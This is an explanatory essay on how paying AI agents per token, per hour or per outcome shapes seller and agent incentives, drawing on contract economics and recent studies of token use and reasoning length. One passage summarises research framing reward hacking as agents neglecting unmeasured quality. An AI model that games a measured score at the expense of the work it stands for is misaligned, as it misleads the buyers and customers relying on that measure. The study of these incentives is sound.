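# Paying AI agents per token, per hour or per outcome, and what each rewards

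## Who pays whom, and for which unit

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. A chatbot replies to a question directly, but an agent may first search a database, read the result, call another program and retry if the call fails. The number of steps varies from run to run. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents*, Yaron Schneider describes agents that call one tool on one run and fifteen on the next. Companies sell agents for customer service, programming, telephone calls and much else. Some charge for the text the model processes, some for the time it runs, and some only for a result. Each unit gives the seller different reasons to do more work, less work or another kind of work.

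The most basic unit is the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, in which language models read and write. Input tokens are everything the model reads, such as instructions, the customer's message and whatever the tools return. Output tokens are what it writes. They usually include reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer, and which the buyer often pays for without seeing them in full. OpenAI calculates a token charge like this, with each rate given per million tokens:

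charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached-input rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and kept, costs less. The token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, its newer tokenizer produces about 30 percent more tokens from the same text than its earlier models did, so the same letter can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per million tokens.

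Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, mainly because they reread the history of the job. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems with an agent that feeds that whole history back into the model at every round. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching.

Payment for an AI agent usually involves three parties: the buyer, who pays for the work; the seller, which supplies the agent; and the model provider, which runs the underlying language model. (Economists call the buyer the "principal" and the seller the "agent", which is confusing when the product is also called an agent.) The buyer may pay the seller in one unit while the seller pays the model provider in another. In 2023 the software company Intercom ran its customer-service agent, Fin, on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cox, of Intercom, told customers that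 the price of $1.90 per resolution, meaning a case the contract counts as solved by the AI agent, was "at cost". Intercom was therefore paid per solved case, but its own costs rose with every token, including those used on cases Fin failed to solve.

Other sellers pass that exposure on. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, charges for call time and then bills the language model's costs separately, as ElevenLabs' *How much does ElevenAgents cost?* explains. Agora, which sells a similar service, includes the model in its price per minute. The seller can also take over the provider's place in the chain: Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* introduced a model for Fin that the company's own AI group had trained. (Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, after the product, as Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* notes.)

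### The units on offer

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, which it recommends for long-running coding and office work. Its cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of ordinary length. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, 80 times as much as Haiku.

Prices per hour are rarer, and they seldom cover everything. Anthropic charges $0.08 per session-hour for its hosted service for running agents, counting only the time the agent is working, and bills tokens separately. In its worked example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, including the $0.08 hourly charge. Voice agents are more often priced by the minute. ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* lists $0.08 for each additional minute of a call, measured from connection to disconnection, with a 95% discount for silences longer than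 ten seconds. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for its GPT-Live voice sessions and bills separately for the model and tools behind the voice.

An action is a single step, such as updating a customer's record. Salesforce (2025) priced each action by its agents at $0.10. In the examples from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, finding out where an order is takes two actions and costs $0.20, while scheduling a repair visit takes five and costs $0.50, because the agent looks up the free appointment times twice. Schneider objects that the buyer cannot foresee how many actions a run will trigger, and that recovering from a failure may add more. Schneider is referring to hidden operations in agent software, such as checkpoints and retries. Salesforce's actions are named business steps and are easier to count, but the repeated look-up shows that the objection still partly applies.

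Salesforce also sells a flat subscription that gives employees unmetered use of its agents for $125 per user per month. Alternatively, customers can pay $2 per conversation, regardless of the outcome.

Intercom's Fin has the best-known price per outcome. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, gives it as $0.99 per resolution, charged at most once per conversation however many steps the agent takes. There is no charge when a procedure fails or the customer asks for a human. Intercom chose this unit partly for commercial reasons. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, the head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, recalls that customers in early 2023 balked at paying for something that might not work. Dave Lynch, a vice-president of engineering, adds that a price based on the model's running cost would have led to an argument about what margin Intercom should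 take.

### One refund, three bills

Suppose a customer contacts a shop because a lamp arrived broken. The AI agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and confirm it.

Suppose a refund takes five calls to the model, averaging 8,000 input tokens each because the model rereads the history every time, and 2,000 output tokens in all. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2 and $10 per million, the 40,000 input tokens cost 8 cents and the output costs 2 cents. If the customer phones instead and the call lasts four minutes, it costs 40 cents at Agora's inclusive rate of $0.10 a minute, or $6 an hour. Fin charges 99 cents for the same refund. These are actual rates applied to invented job sizes.

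| | Per token | Per hour, metered by the minute | Per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job goes as expected | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.99 |
| It takes three times the work | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.99 |
| It fails after the expected work | $0.10 | $0.40 | nothing |

The table shows who pays when a task overruns or fails. Under per-token billing, the buyer pays for both. The buyer also pays for both under hourly billing, as long as the extra work takes extra time. If the agent uses three times the tokens in the same four minutes, the buyer still pays 40 cents and Agora, whose price includes the model, covers the extra cost. The table doesn't show which unit is cheapest, because the ten cents buys only the use of a model, while the 99 cents also covers building and maintaining the agent.

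Under the outcome price, the seller bears the cost of difficult and failed attempts. If its model costs match those in the first column, it keeps 89 cents on a smooth refund and 69 cents on a laborious one, before other expenses, and loses 10 cents on a failed one. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* put Fin's resolution rate at 65%, which at 99 cents per resolution means about 64 cents of revenue per conversation attempted. O'Reilly says Intercom now carries "a lot of the risk".

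Under every one of these prices, the shop still bears some of the cost of a failed attempt, because the customer still wants a refund and the shop has to pay an employee to deal with it. The shop can also pay for failures that nobody reports. Fin's terms count a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, so a customer who gives up can cost the shop 99 cents.

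Tripled work is plausible. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same programming problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and some runs used up to thirty times as many as others. The models predicted their own token use poorly and systematically underestimated it. Refunds are simpler than software repairs and probably vary less, but a buyer paying by the token still takes on a cost that neither side can estimate well in advance.

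### Moral hazard, and the older contracts

The buyer often cannot tell whether a long job had to be long, which is a more serious problem than an unpredictable bill. Moral hazard arises when the buyer cannot see a choice the seller makes and the two want different choices. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, give the example of a user who hands over medical records to be summarised. The user wants the most capable model, but the seller would rather run a cheaper one, and the user cannot see which one runs. *Teaming Up with AI* argues that payment per token can reward wordiness and that a subscription can reward lower quality. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, divide the seller's hidden choice into which model to run and how many tokens to use. Moral hazard requires both a hidden choice and conflicting interests, so per-token billing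 would do the shop little harm if it could watch the refund being processed and knew that five calls were enough.

Public bodies and large firms have long bought work they could not fully observe, and each unit of sale for AI agents has a rough counterpart among their contracts. Paying per token resembles a cost-plus contract, in which the buyer repays the seller's allowed costs plus a fee, and so bears any overruns. Paying per hour is a time-and-materials contract, in which the buyer pays an hourly rate plus the cost of materials. Anthropic's hosted agents fit this description closely, with tokens as the materials, but the hourly charge is only about a seventh of the bill, while labour is usually a large part of the bill for human work. A flat fee or a fee per result resembles a fixed-price contract, in which the buyer pays a set sum for a defined job whatever it costs the seller.

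Paying per token resembles a cost-plus contract, but differs in two ways that affect incentives. First, a cost-plus buyer reimburses costs that it can in principle audit, while a token buyer pays a list price that includes the provider's margin and never sees the cost. If the provider's computing costs halve, the cost-plus buyer's bill falls, but the token buyer's stays the same until the provider chooses to cut the price. Second, a cost-plus fee can be a fixed sum, so that the seller earns no extra profit when a job costs more, whereas a company selling tokens above cost profits from each additional token. Outsiders can't easily tell how large that profit is. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* gives AI companies gross margins of 50–60%, but that figure describes whole companies rather than token sales.

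A builder on a fixed price has to finish the defined job, but a fixed fee for an AI agent may be due even if the agent fails. Salesforce's $125 a month buys access, and the buyer owes it whether or not the agent ever processes a refund correctly. A fee per result is closer to the builder's arrangement, but a builder who walks away has broken a contract, while the seller of an agent that fails only misses out on the 99-cent fee.

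### How payment reaches the model's behaviour

Buyers pay companies, not models, and a model processing a refund ordinarily has no information about the shop's contract. A model can respond to rewards if someone describes them in its instructions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched its choice almost exactly where the stated payoffs predicted. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating an AI agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus the cost of the work, and concede that this partly conflates agents with their providers. Separating the two means asking how a company's revenue could alter what the buyer receives. There are four routes: the seller reports the usage, selects the model and its effort level, designs the product around the model, and may train the model.

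A seller can overstate the number of tokens used without changing the model. The seller both reports the count and sends the invoice, and a buyer who cannot read the reasoning tokens has little to check the count against. This opportunity is not evidence that any seller has overstated its count.

Selection affects cost immediately. Anthropic's prices vary eightyfold, so a seller on a fixed fee can save a great deal by sending refund requests to a smaller model, or by setting a lower effort level, which limits how much the model reasons. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a real case as preliminary evidence. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse at complex engineering. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model determine how long to think and moving the default effort level to the middle of the range. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen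 interpret these changes as raising the provider's profit at the users' expense. That interpretation fits subscribers, whose fee stays the same when the model thinks less, but when customers pay by the token, shorter thinking cuts Anthropic's revenue along with its costs. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen themselves say the changes were meant to use tokens more efficiently and answer faster. The case therefore shows that a seller's setting can lower quality for some users, but not why the seller changed it.

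Product design has slower but broader effects. It determines how often an agent retries, how long its replies run and how easily a customer can reach a person. O'Reilly says that with outcome pricing "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". Such a company could make it hard to reach a person, since it earns nothing when one takes over. But by default, Fin hands the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one or shows frustration, and Intercom does not charge for those handovers. A seller that wants to keep its customers has reasons to forgo some of the revenue its pricing would allow.

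Intercom built Apex by further training an existing model. VentureBeat reports that it used reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher score, and based the scores on real resolution outcomes. The training therefore rewards something close to the event that triggers the 99-cent charge. A model trained this way will tend towards whatever produces resolutions, most obviously better answers. Fin credits the second version of Apex with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, in which the customer has said that the answer helped. An agent cannot get that confirmation merely by exhausting the customer's patience.

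## How a payment rule changes the work: a simple model

How much work a seller puts into a task depends on how much a little more work would cost and how much it would add to the seller's pay. Sreenivas and Larson modeled this choice for the case where the buyer sees the result but not how many tokens or which language model the seller used.

They start with a curve that relates tokens to success. If the AI agent spends x tokens on a task, its chance of success is

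q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the ceiling that the language model's success rate approaches as it uses more tokens, and k sets how quickly the rate rises. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. With k = 0.0005, the agent gets halfway to its ceiling after about 1,400 tokens, and each further 1,400 tokens halve the remaining gap.

Suppose the seller earns a price p for each success and nothing for a failure, and each token costs it c. Its expected profit is

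p × M(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

One more token raises the seller's expected pay by pMke^(−kx) and its costs by c. The seller gains by continuing as long as the extra pay is larger, so it stops where the two are equal:

x* = (1/k) × ln(pMk/c)

If p is below c/(Mk), even the first token costs more than it brings in, so the seller does no work. Sreenivas and Larson call this minimum the activation threshold and express it, like the price, as a share of what a success is worth to the buyer.

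The efficient amount of work is the amount that leaves buyer and seller best off together. The same formula gives this amount when the buyer's full value replaces p, so a seller that earns less than the full value stops too early. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* traces this result to Bengt Holmstrom's 1982 theory of teams, in which people do too little work because they bear the full burden of their effort but receive only part of what it produces.

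### A success worth two dollars

Suppose a language model has M = 0.9 and k = 0.0005, tokens cost $0.00001 each ($10 per million), and success at the task is worth $2 to the buyer. The efficient amount is then about 9,000 tokens, which cost 9 cents and give an 89% chance of success.

A seller that earns $1 per success, half of the success's value, stops at about 7,600 tokens and still succeeds 88% of the time. The 1,400 tokens it skips would add just one percentage point. At 3 cents per success, barely above the activation threshold of 2.2 cents, the seller stops at about 600 tokens and succeeds about 23% of the time. Payment per success therefore sharply reduces the work only when the price is close to the seller's costs.

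A buyer who can set the price will choose a fairly low one. Sreenivas and Larson show that the best share for the buyer to pay is the square root of the activation threshold. Here the threshold is 1.1% of $2, so the buyer pays 10.5%, or 21 cents per success. At that price the seller uses 4,500 tokens, half the efficient amount, and succeeds 81% of the time. The buyer accepts the extra failures because raising the price would also mean paying more for the successes it would get anyway.

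Now suppose the seller charges its costs plus 25%. It earns a quarter of a cent in profit for every thousand tokens, whether or not the task succeeds. Going from 9,000 to 18,000 tokens doubles that profit and costs the buyer another 11 cents, but it raises the success rate only from 89% to 90%, an improvement worth 2 cents.

| Payment | Tokens | Success | Seller's profit (cents) | Buyer's gain (cents) |
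|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per success | 7,600 | 88% | 80 | 88 |
| $0.21 per success | 4,500 | 81% | 12 | 144 |
| $0.03 per success | 600 | 23% | 0.1 | 46 |
| Cost plus 25%, efficient amount | 9,000 | 89% | 2.3 | 167 |
| Cost plus 25%, twice that amount | 18,000 | 90% | 4.5 | 157 |

The cost-plus rule gives the seller no reason to stop before the buyer leaves. A buyer with no alternative would still gain a little from the deal until the bill reached $1.80, at 144,000 tokens. If there were a competing seller, the buyer would probably leave much sooner. A buyer who could set the token limit would choose about 8,600, close to the efficient amount, so the waste comes from the seller's control over the quantity, not from billing by the token. But the buyer would need to know the curve to set that limit well.

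The table also shows that waste can matter less than price. The buyer does better paying cost plus 25% for twice the necessary tokens than paying $1 per success, and the seller would have to use about 74,000 tokens to reverse that. Tokens are cheap in this example compared with the value of the task, but the comparison would be much closer for a task worth ten cents.

Adding a flat fee to any of these prices changes the seller's profit but not how much work it does, because the fee is the same however much it does. With a flat fee alone, the seller in this model would do no work. Sreenivas and Larson describe an arrangement that produces the efficient amount of work. The seller pays the buyer in advance for the right to do the job, up to $1.69 in this model, and then receives the full $2 per success. Economists call this selling the firm, and Sreenivas and Larson concede that it is not always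 realistic.

### The price at which a better model pays

The seller also chooses which language model to run. Suppose a better model has a ceiling of 98%, the same k and twice the cost per token. To compare the two, the seller works out the best number of tokens for each and the profit at that number.

At low prices, the seller earns more with the cheap model. But each extra cent in price raises expected profit by a cent multiplied by the model's success rate, so profit from the better model rises faster and eventually overtakes. In this example, the seller switches at 86 cents per success. A small price increase can therefore cause a jump in quality, here from an 88% success rate to 93%, with fewer tokens used.

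The seller may never switch models. If the better model costs too much for what it adds, the threshold is above the task's full value, and no share of that value will get the seller to use it. If the better model has both the higher ceiling and the lower activation threshold, the seller always uses it. Even when a switch is possible, the buyer may not want to pay for it. Raising the price from 21 to 86 cents would cut this buyer's gain from $1.44 to $1.06, even though the better model, used efficiently, would create 7 cents more value in total for buyer and seller.

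Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory on six small open-weight models from the Llama 3.2, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 4 families. The models answered 2,962 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For each model, the researchers measured the percentage of questions it answered correctly within each token limit and fitted the curve to the results. They had to add a burn-in period because a model may write hundreds of tokens before it can give any answer. On MATH, this period ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama to 1,009 for the larger DeepSeek. With this period included, the curve accounted for at least 98% of the variation in every case.

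They then had a bandit algorithm, a program that learns by trial and error which option earns the most, make the seller's decision. In each of 2,000 rounds, it was assigned a random share of the value, chose a model and a token limit, and received its profit on 16 questions as feedback. The table compares the share at which it learned to switch models with the share the theory predicted.

| Cheaper and better model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
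|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

In all ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch, the learned threshold was within 16% of the predicted one. In the other four, the theory predicted no switch and the algorithm didn't make one.

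This is good evidence that the curve describes these models, but weaker evidence about how sellers behave. The researchers programmed the algorithm to pursue profit and gave it variables that matched the form of their profit formula. A simpler version showed similar trends but took longer to learn. They also set the token costs themselves, usually so that a switch would occur, so the thresholds don't show where a real seller would change models at market prices.

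Language models were less exact when they made the seller's decision. Sreenivas and Larson told three larger models to maximise profit and showed them their last 20 decisions. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, but they erred towards too little work, buying fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

The curve is too simple because it never turns down. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, had language models play employees supervising a programming agent on real software repairs. They told some of these employees to keep asking for more work, and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. The persistent ones used 21,100 tokens per task and the thrifty ones 9,400, yet their success rates were almost equal, at 48.8% and 48.2%. Persistence lowered success from 67% to 62% on easy repairs but raised it from 25% to 40%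 on hard ones. A buyer would therefore need to know how hard a task was before calling a large bill wasteful. Xu and colleagues also note that their instructions produced the persistence, so the experiment does not show that billing by the token would produce it.

### Work that the payment leaves out

So far the seller has had only one kind of work. Most jobs involve several, and a contract may measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Factory piece rates raise the same problem, because a worker paid per item may make more items but take less care over them.

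The economists' answer depends on how much unmeasured work the seller gives up for each additional unit of measured work. Ignoring risk and measurement error, the best rate of pay for measured work is

value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × amount displaced)

For example, suppose a unit of speed is worth $1 to the buyer, and each unit displaces half a unit of care. If care is worth $1.50 a unit, the buyer should pay 25 cents for each unit of speed. If care is worth $2 a unit, the buyer should pay nothing for speed, even if it can be measured perfectly. But if doing the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, the amount displaced is negative, and the buyer should pay more for the measured work. A more capable language model might have this effect in customer service if it closes more cases and makes fewer mistakes.

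Holmstrom and Milgrom make the strongest version of this argument with the example of a home-repair contractor. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. The contractor can move effort freely between the two. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

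This seems to contradict Sreenivas and Larson, whose seller does nothing for a flat fee. The results differ because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the buyer asks. An AI company doesn't enjoy handling a refund well, but it may make the effort because it wants the customer to renew. How well a flat fee works therefore depends on the seller's other reasons to do the job properly.

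Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to AI agents. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent has limited effort to divide, and that its behaviour responds to the evaluation. They prove that, under these conditions, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than would be best for the person it works for, and typically puts in less. They call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The term is strong, since the result also covers mild neglect. The proof also assumes that total effort is fixed, so it excludes cases where measured work makes unmeasured work easier.

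Their argument about tools applies more directly to agents. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since an agent can use both correctly and still pass the wrong result from one to the other. If every pair interacts, five tools give at least 15 things to check and twenty give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as quickly, it covers a shrinking share of the work. Wang and Huang assume this growth rather than measure it. They are also writing about the scores that shape a model's behaviour, not about billing, though the two overlap when a seller trains its agent on something close to what it bills for, as Intercom did with resolutions.

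### How much weight to put on outcomes

A contract can pay partly for inputs and partly for outcomes. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, give a rule for the split, known as the informativeness principle. They suppose that the buyer cannot see the seller's effort but has two imperfect readings of it, the outcome and a report of costs or hours. Then

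weight on outcomes ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal ÷ noise in the outcome signal

Noise here means variance, the square of the standard deviation. If cost reports scatter twice as widely around true effort as outcomes do, outcomes should have four times the weight, or 80% of the variable pay. (Accenture, a consulting firm, has given money to Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford, but the ratio is a standard result from the 1980s.)

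In this model the seller's effort depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the buyer can move weight from one signal to the other without changing how hard the seller works, but doing so changes how much the seller's pay varies by chance. A seller that dislikes risk wants compensation for that variation, and the compensation grows with the square of each weight multiplied by that signal's noise. The ratio above keeps this compensation as small as possible. When both signals are very noisy, any variable pay costs the buyer a lot in compensation and provides little incentive, so the contract should move towards a flat retainer.

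The formula does not include how easily the buyer can see a signal. Tokens are easy to count, but the count can double between two runs at the same problem, so it is a poor guide to useful effort. That favours paying for outcomes. Bai and colleagues, who measured this variation, still expect payment by consumption to remain the most practical option until someone can estimate an agent's costs before it starts. Their concern is the seller, who must quote a price without knowing what the job will cost. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos leave out that risk because they assume the seller knows its own costs.

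Their formula also treats errors in the signals as random. A seller that can raise its token count at will introduces a bias in its own favour, which is worse than random error. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos warn of a similar danger with outcome measures, because people who know their results are being measured may work on the records instead of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when manipulating a measure wastes resources, the buyer has a reason to weaken the incentive even if the measure contains no random error.

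### What the theories assume

Sreenivas and Larson's most important assumption is that the buyer observes quality correctly. In their experiments, a program compared each answer with a known solution, so the seller earned money only for correct answers. A shop has no known solutions to compare its refunds with. If its contract also pays for some wrong answers, the formula for x* still describes the seller's best choice, but M and k now describe the chance of passing the contract's check. The seller will buy the tokens that help it pass, whether or not they help the customer.

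Sreenivas and Larson also assume that checking is free, but they show that a fixed cost for checking every task would leave the best price unchanged and only reduce the buyer's gain. In the example, the buyer would give up on the arrangement only if a check cost more than $1.44. Checking a sample of tasks would be cheaper, but it could change the seller's behaviour, and they leave that case for later work.

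The seller in the model knows what a success is worth to the buyer, handles fairly similar tasks, and has no reputation to protect. A real seller might do more than x* to keep a customer, or less if it overestimates how easy the task is. The calibration comes from small models answering exam questions, but an agent that handles refunds also has to deal with tools that fail and customers who leave out details, and it may have to decide whether the refund is justified.

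## Paying per token: reasons to generate more than the task needs

A company that sells tokens above cost profits from every extra token an AI agent uses. But a model's training or the buyer's settings can also lengthen the work, so long output doesn't prove that the company acted on this incentive. The likely cause depends on whether the extra tokens come from a wordy answer, from reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping, or from more attempts than the job needs.

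### Wordy answers

Wordiness comes largely from training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text did not help. The AI judges that researchers use to compare finished models can have the same bias, so a developer that wants to do well in those comparisons has a reason to favour long answers even if it gives its model away.

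Not all AI judges and reward models favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five AI judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had five reward models choose between right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One chose correctly 84% of the time when the right solution was wordy, but only 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the right solution was concise, so training a model to score well with them might even shorten its answers.

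Revenue is a weaker explanation for long answers, because the visible answer is usually a small part of the bill. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text. A seller who wanted more revenue would gain more by lengthening the reasoning, which the buyer often cannot read.

### Reasoning past the point of benefit

Some reasoning is worth paying for. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), turning on reasoning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% but used 4.5 times as many tokens. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) calculated that reasoning models were better value on hard mathematics questions once a wrong answer cost the user more than 20 cents.

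Models often keep reasoning after they have an answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after the earliest step at which they would have given their final answer. Not all of those tokens were wasted, since the count includes tokens a model used to check an answer it then kept.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut off the reasoning of six open-weight models at many points and measured accuracy by having each model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak. The loss is probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. A buyer also couldn't have stopped at the peak,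 because it was known only afterwards.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. The amount of surplus reasoning is not closely related to the loss of accuracy. Guan and colleagues found the most surplus on a set of mathematics problems, where it made up 78.8% of tokens but lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, it made up 61.4% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 17 points.

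The researchers ran these models themselves, so no seller earned money from the extra tokens. Training alone can therefore produce overlong reasoning, but a company paid by the token has less reason to fix it.

The bill also depends on the effort level, which many services let the buyer choose. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, call this a credence good, meaning a service whose necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A car owner whose engine now runs well may still not know whether it needed the new part. To test whether the extra effort was necessary, Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on the same tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The agent reasoned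 more at each step and took nearly twice as many steps, rereading a growing history each time.

Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks it could solve in 5.4 calls at low reasoning effort, and it cost more than four times as much.

A buyer who doesn't set an effort level gets the seller's default. Moon (2026) found in *The Price of Thinking* that the GPT-5.6 models defaulted to medium effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 defaulted to high. Even when the default is documented, the buyer may not know what it will cost. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 uses high effort when a request leaves the setting out, but requests that explicitly asked for high effort cost about a cent more each, on average. Moon detected no difference in accuracy, but the test had only 30 problems and could have missed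 a gain of several points.

### Retries and extra attempts

An agent can also lengthen a job by repeating itself. When Bai and colleagues compared four runs at the same programming problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. In the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats.

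The models also differed in how long they persisted with tasks they could not solve. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task. A buyer who pays per token pays for these failed attempts in full, so some of the jobs that earn the seller the most are ones the agent fails.

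Much of this extra token use depends on the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and determines what it rereads. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. A company that sells both the harness and the tokens profits each time the model rereads something, while a company that buys its tokens from another company and charges customers a fixed price has to pay for the rereading.

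A buyer who writes a vague brief may also pay for reasoning that a clearer one would have made unnecessary. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent at low effort fixed one bug 47% of the time from only the original bug report. High effort raised that to 99%, but so did a better-structured description of the same bug.

Sellers can also run several attempts, or several agents, side by side and keep the best result. The buyer then pays for the discarded attempts too.

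### Why a rival may not prevent it

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can waste a good deal of its customers' money before losing them to a competitor. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while answering, as opposed to during training. In the paper's example, two providers can each use a little of it or a lot. Both charge their costs plus 25%, and the buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

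| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Buyer's gain | Profit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The first provider earns four times as much in high mode. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the buyer but cost 75 cents to produce. Total welfare, the buyer's gain plus the provider's profit, therefore falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

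The second provider cannot prevent this because it can offer the buyer a gain of at most 37.5 cents, while the first provider's wasteful mode still offers 55 cents. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that when buyers always choose the best offer, the strongest provider uses as much computing as it can while still beating its rivals' best possible offer. If the second provider's low mode cost 35 cents to run instead of 50, it could offer a gain of 56 cents, and the first provider would have to return to low mode to keep the customer.

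The result depends on the fixed margin. If the first provider could set any price for this task, it could stay in low mode, charge almost $1.02 and earn about 77 cents, far more than in high mode. It would have no reason to waste computing, though the buyer would be worse off. In practice, a provider sets one price per token for many tasks, so using more tokens is an easier way to raise the bill for any one of them.

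Artola Velasco and colleagues then simulated markets with real models, using listed token prices and assuming the same 25% margin. In one market, nine providers ran Llama and Qwen models on school mathematics problems. Each could generate up to 64 answers to a question and return the one a reward model scored highest. The price of anarchy, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the market reaches, was 1.19, a loss of about 16%. In a second market, with three reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6%, but those providers had a narrower choice. The researchers could not control how long the models reasoned, so they sorted finished answers into five groups by length. Both figures depend on the assumed value of a correct answer, so neither is an estimate of waste in the actual market.

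### Buying by auction

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer's task. Each provider states the quality it can deliver and a price, and a platform picks the offer with the largest gain for the buyer. The winner's payment is

payment = value of the winner's work − gain offered by the runner-up

The formula does not include the winner's price. The winner's profit is the payment minus its costs, so it earns the most by choosing the mode with the greatest difference between value and cost. Providers have no reason to ask for more than their costs, because a higher price would only make them less likely to win.

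In the two-provider example, the first provider would win with its low mode, and total welfare would return to $1.15. The provider would be paid 90 cents and keep 65 cents as profit. The buyer would gain 50 cents, down from 55 cents in the wasteful market. The auction removes the waste, but the savings go to the seller when there is no strong runner-up.

With the nine ordinary models, the auction raised the simulated buyers' gain by 29% and total welfare by 25%, while the providers' profits fell by 28%. The number of answers generated per question fell from 16 to 2. With the reasoning models, buyers' gain rose by 2.8% and total welfare by 4%, but the winner's profit was three times the providers' average in the ordinary market.

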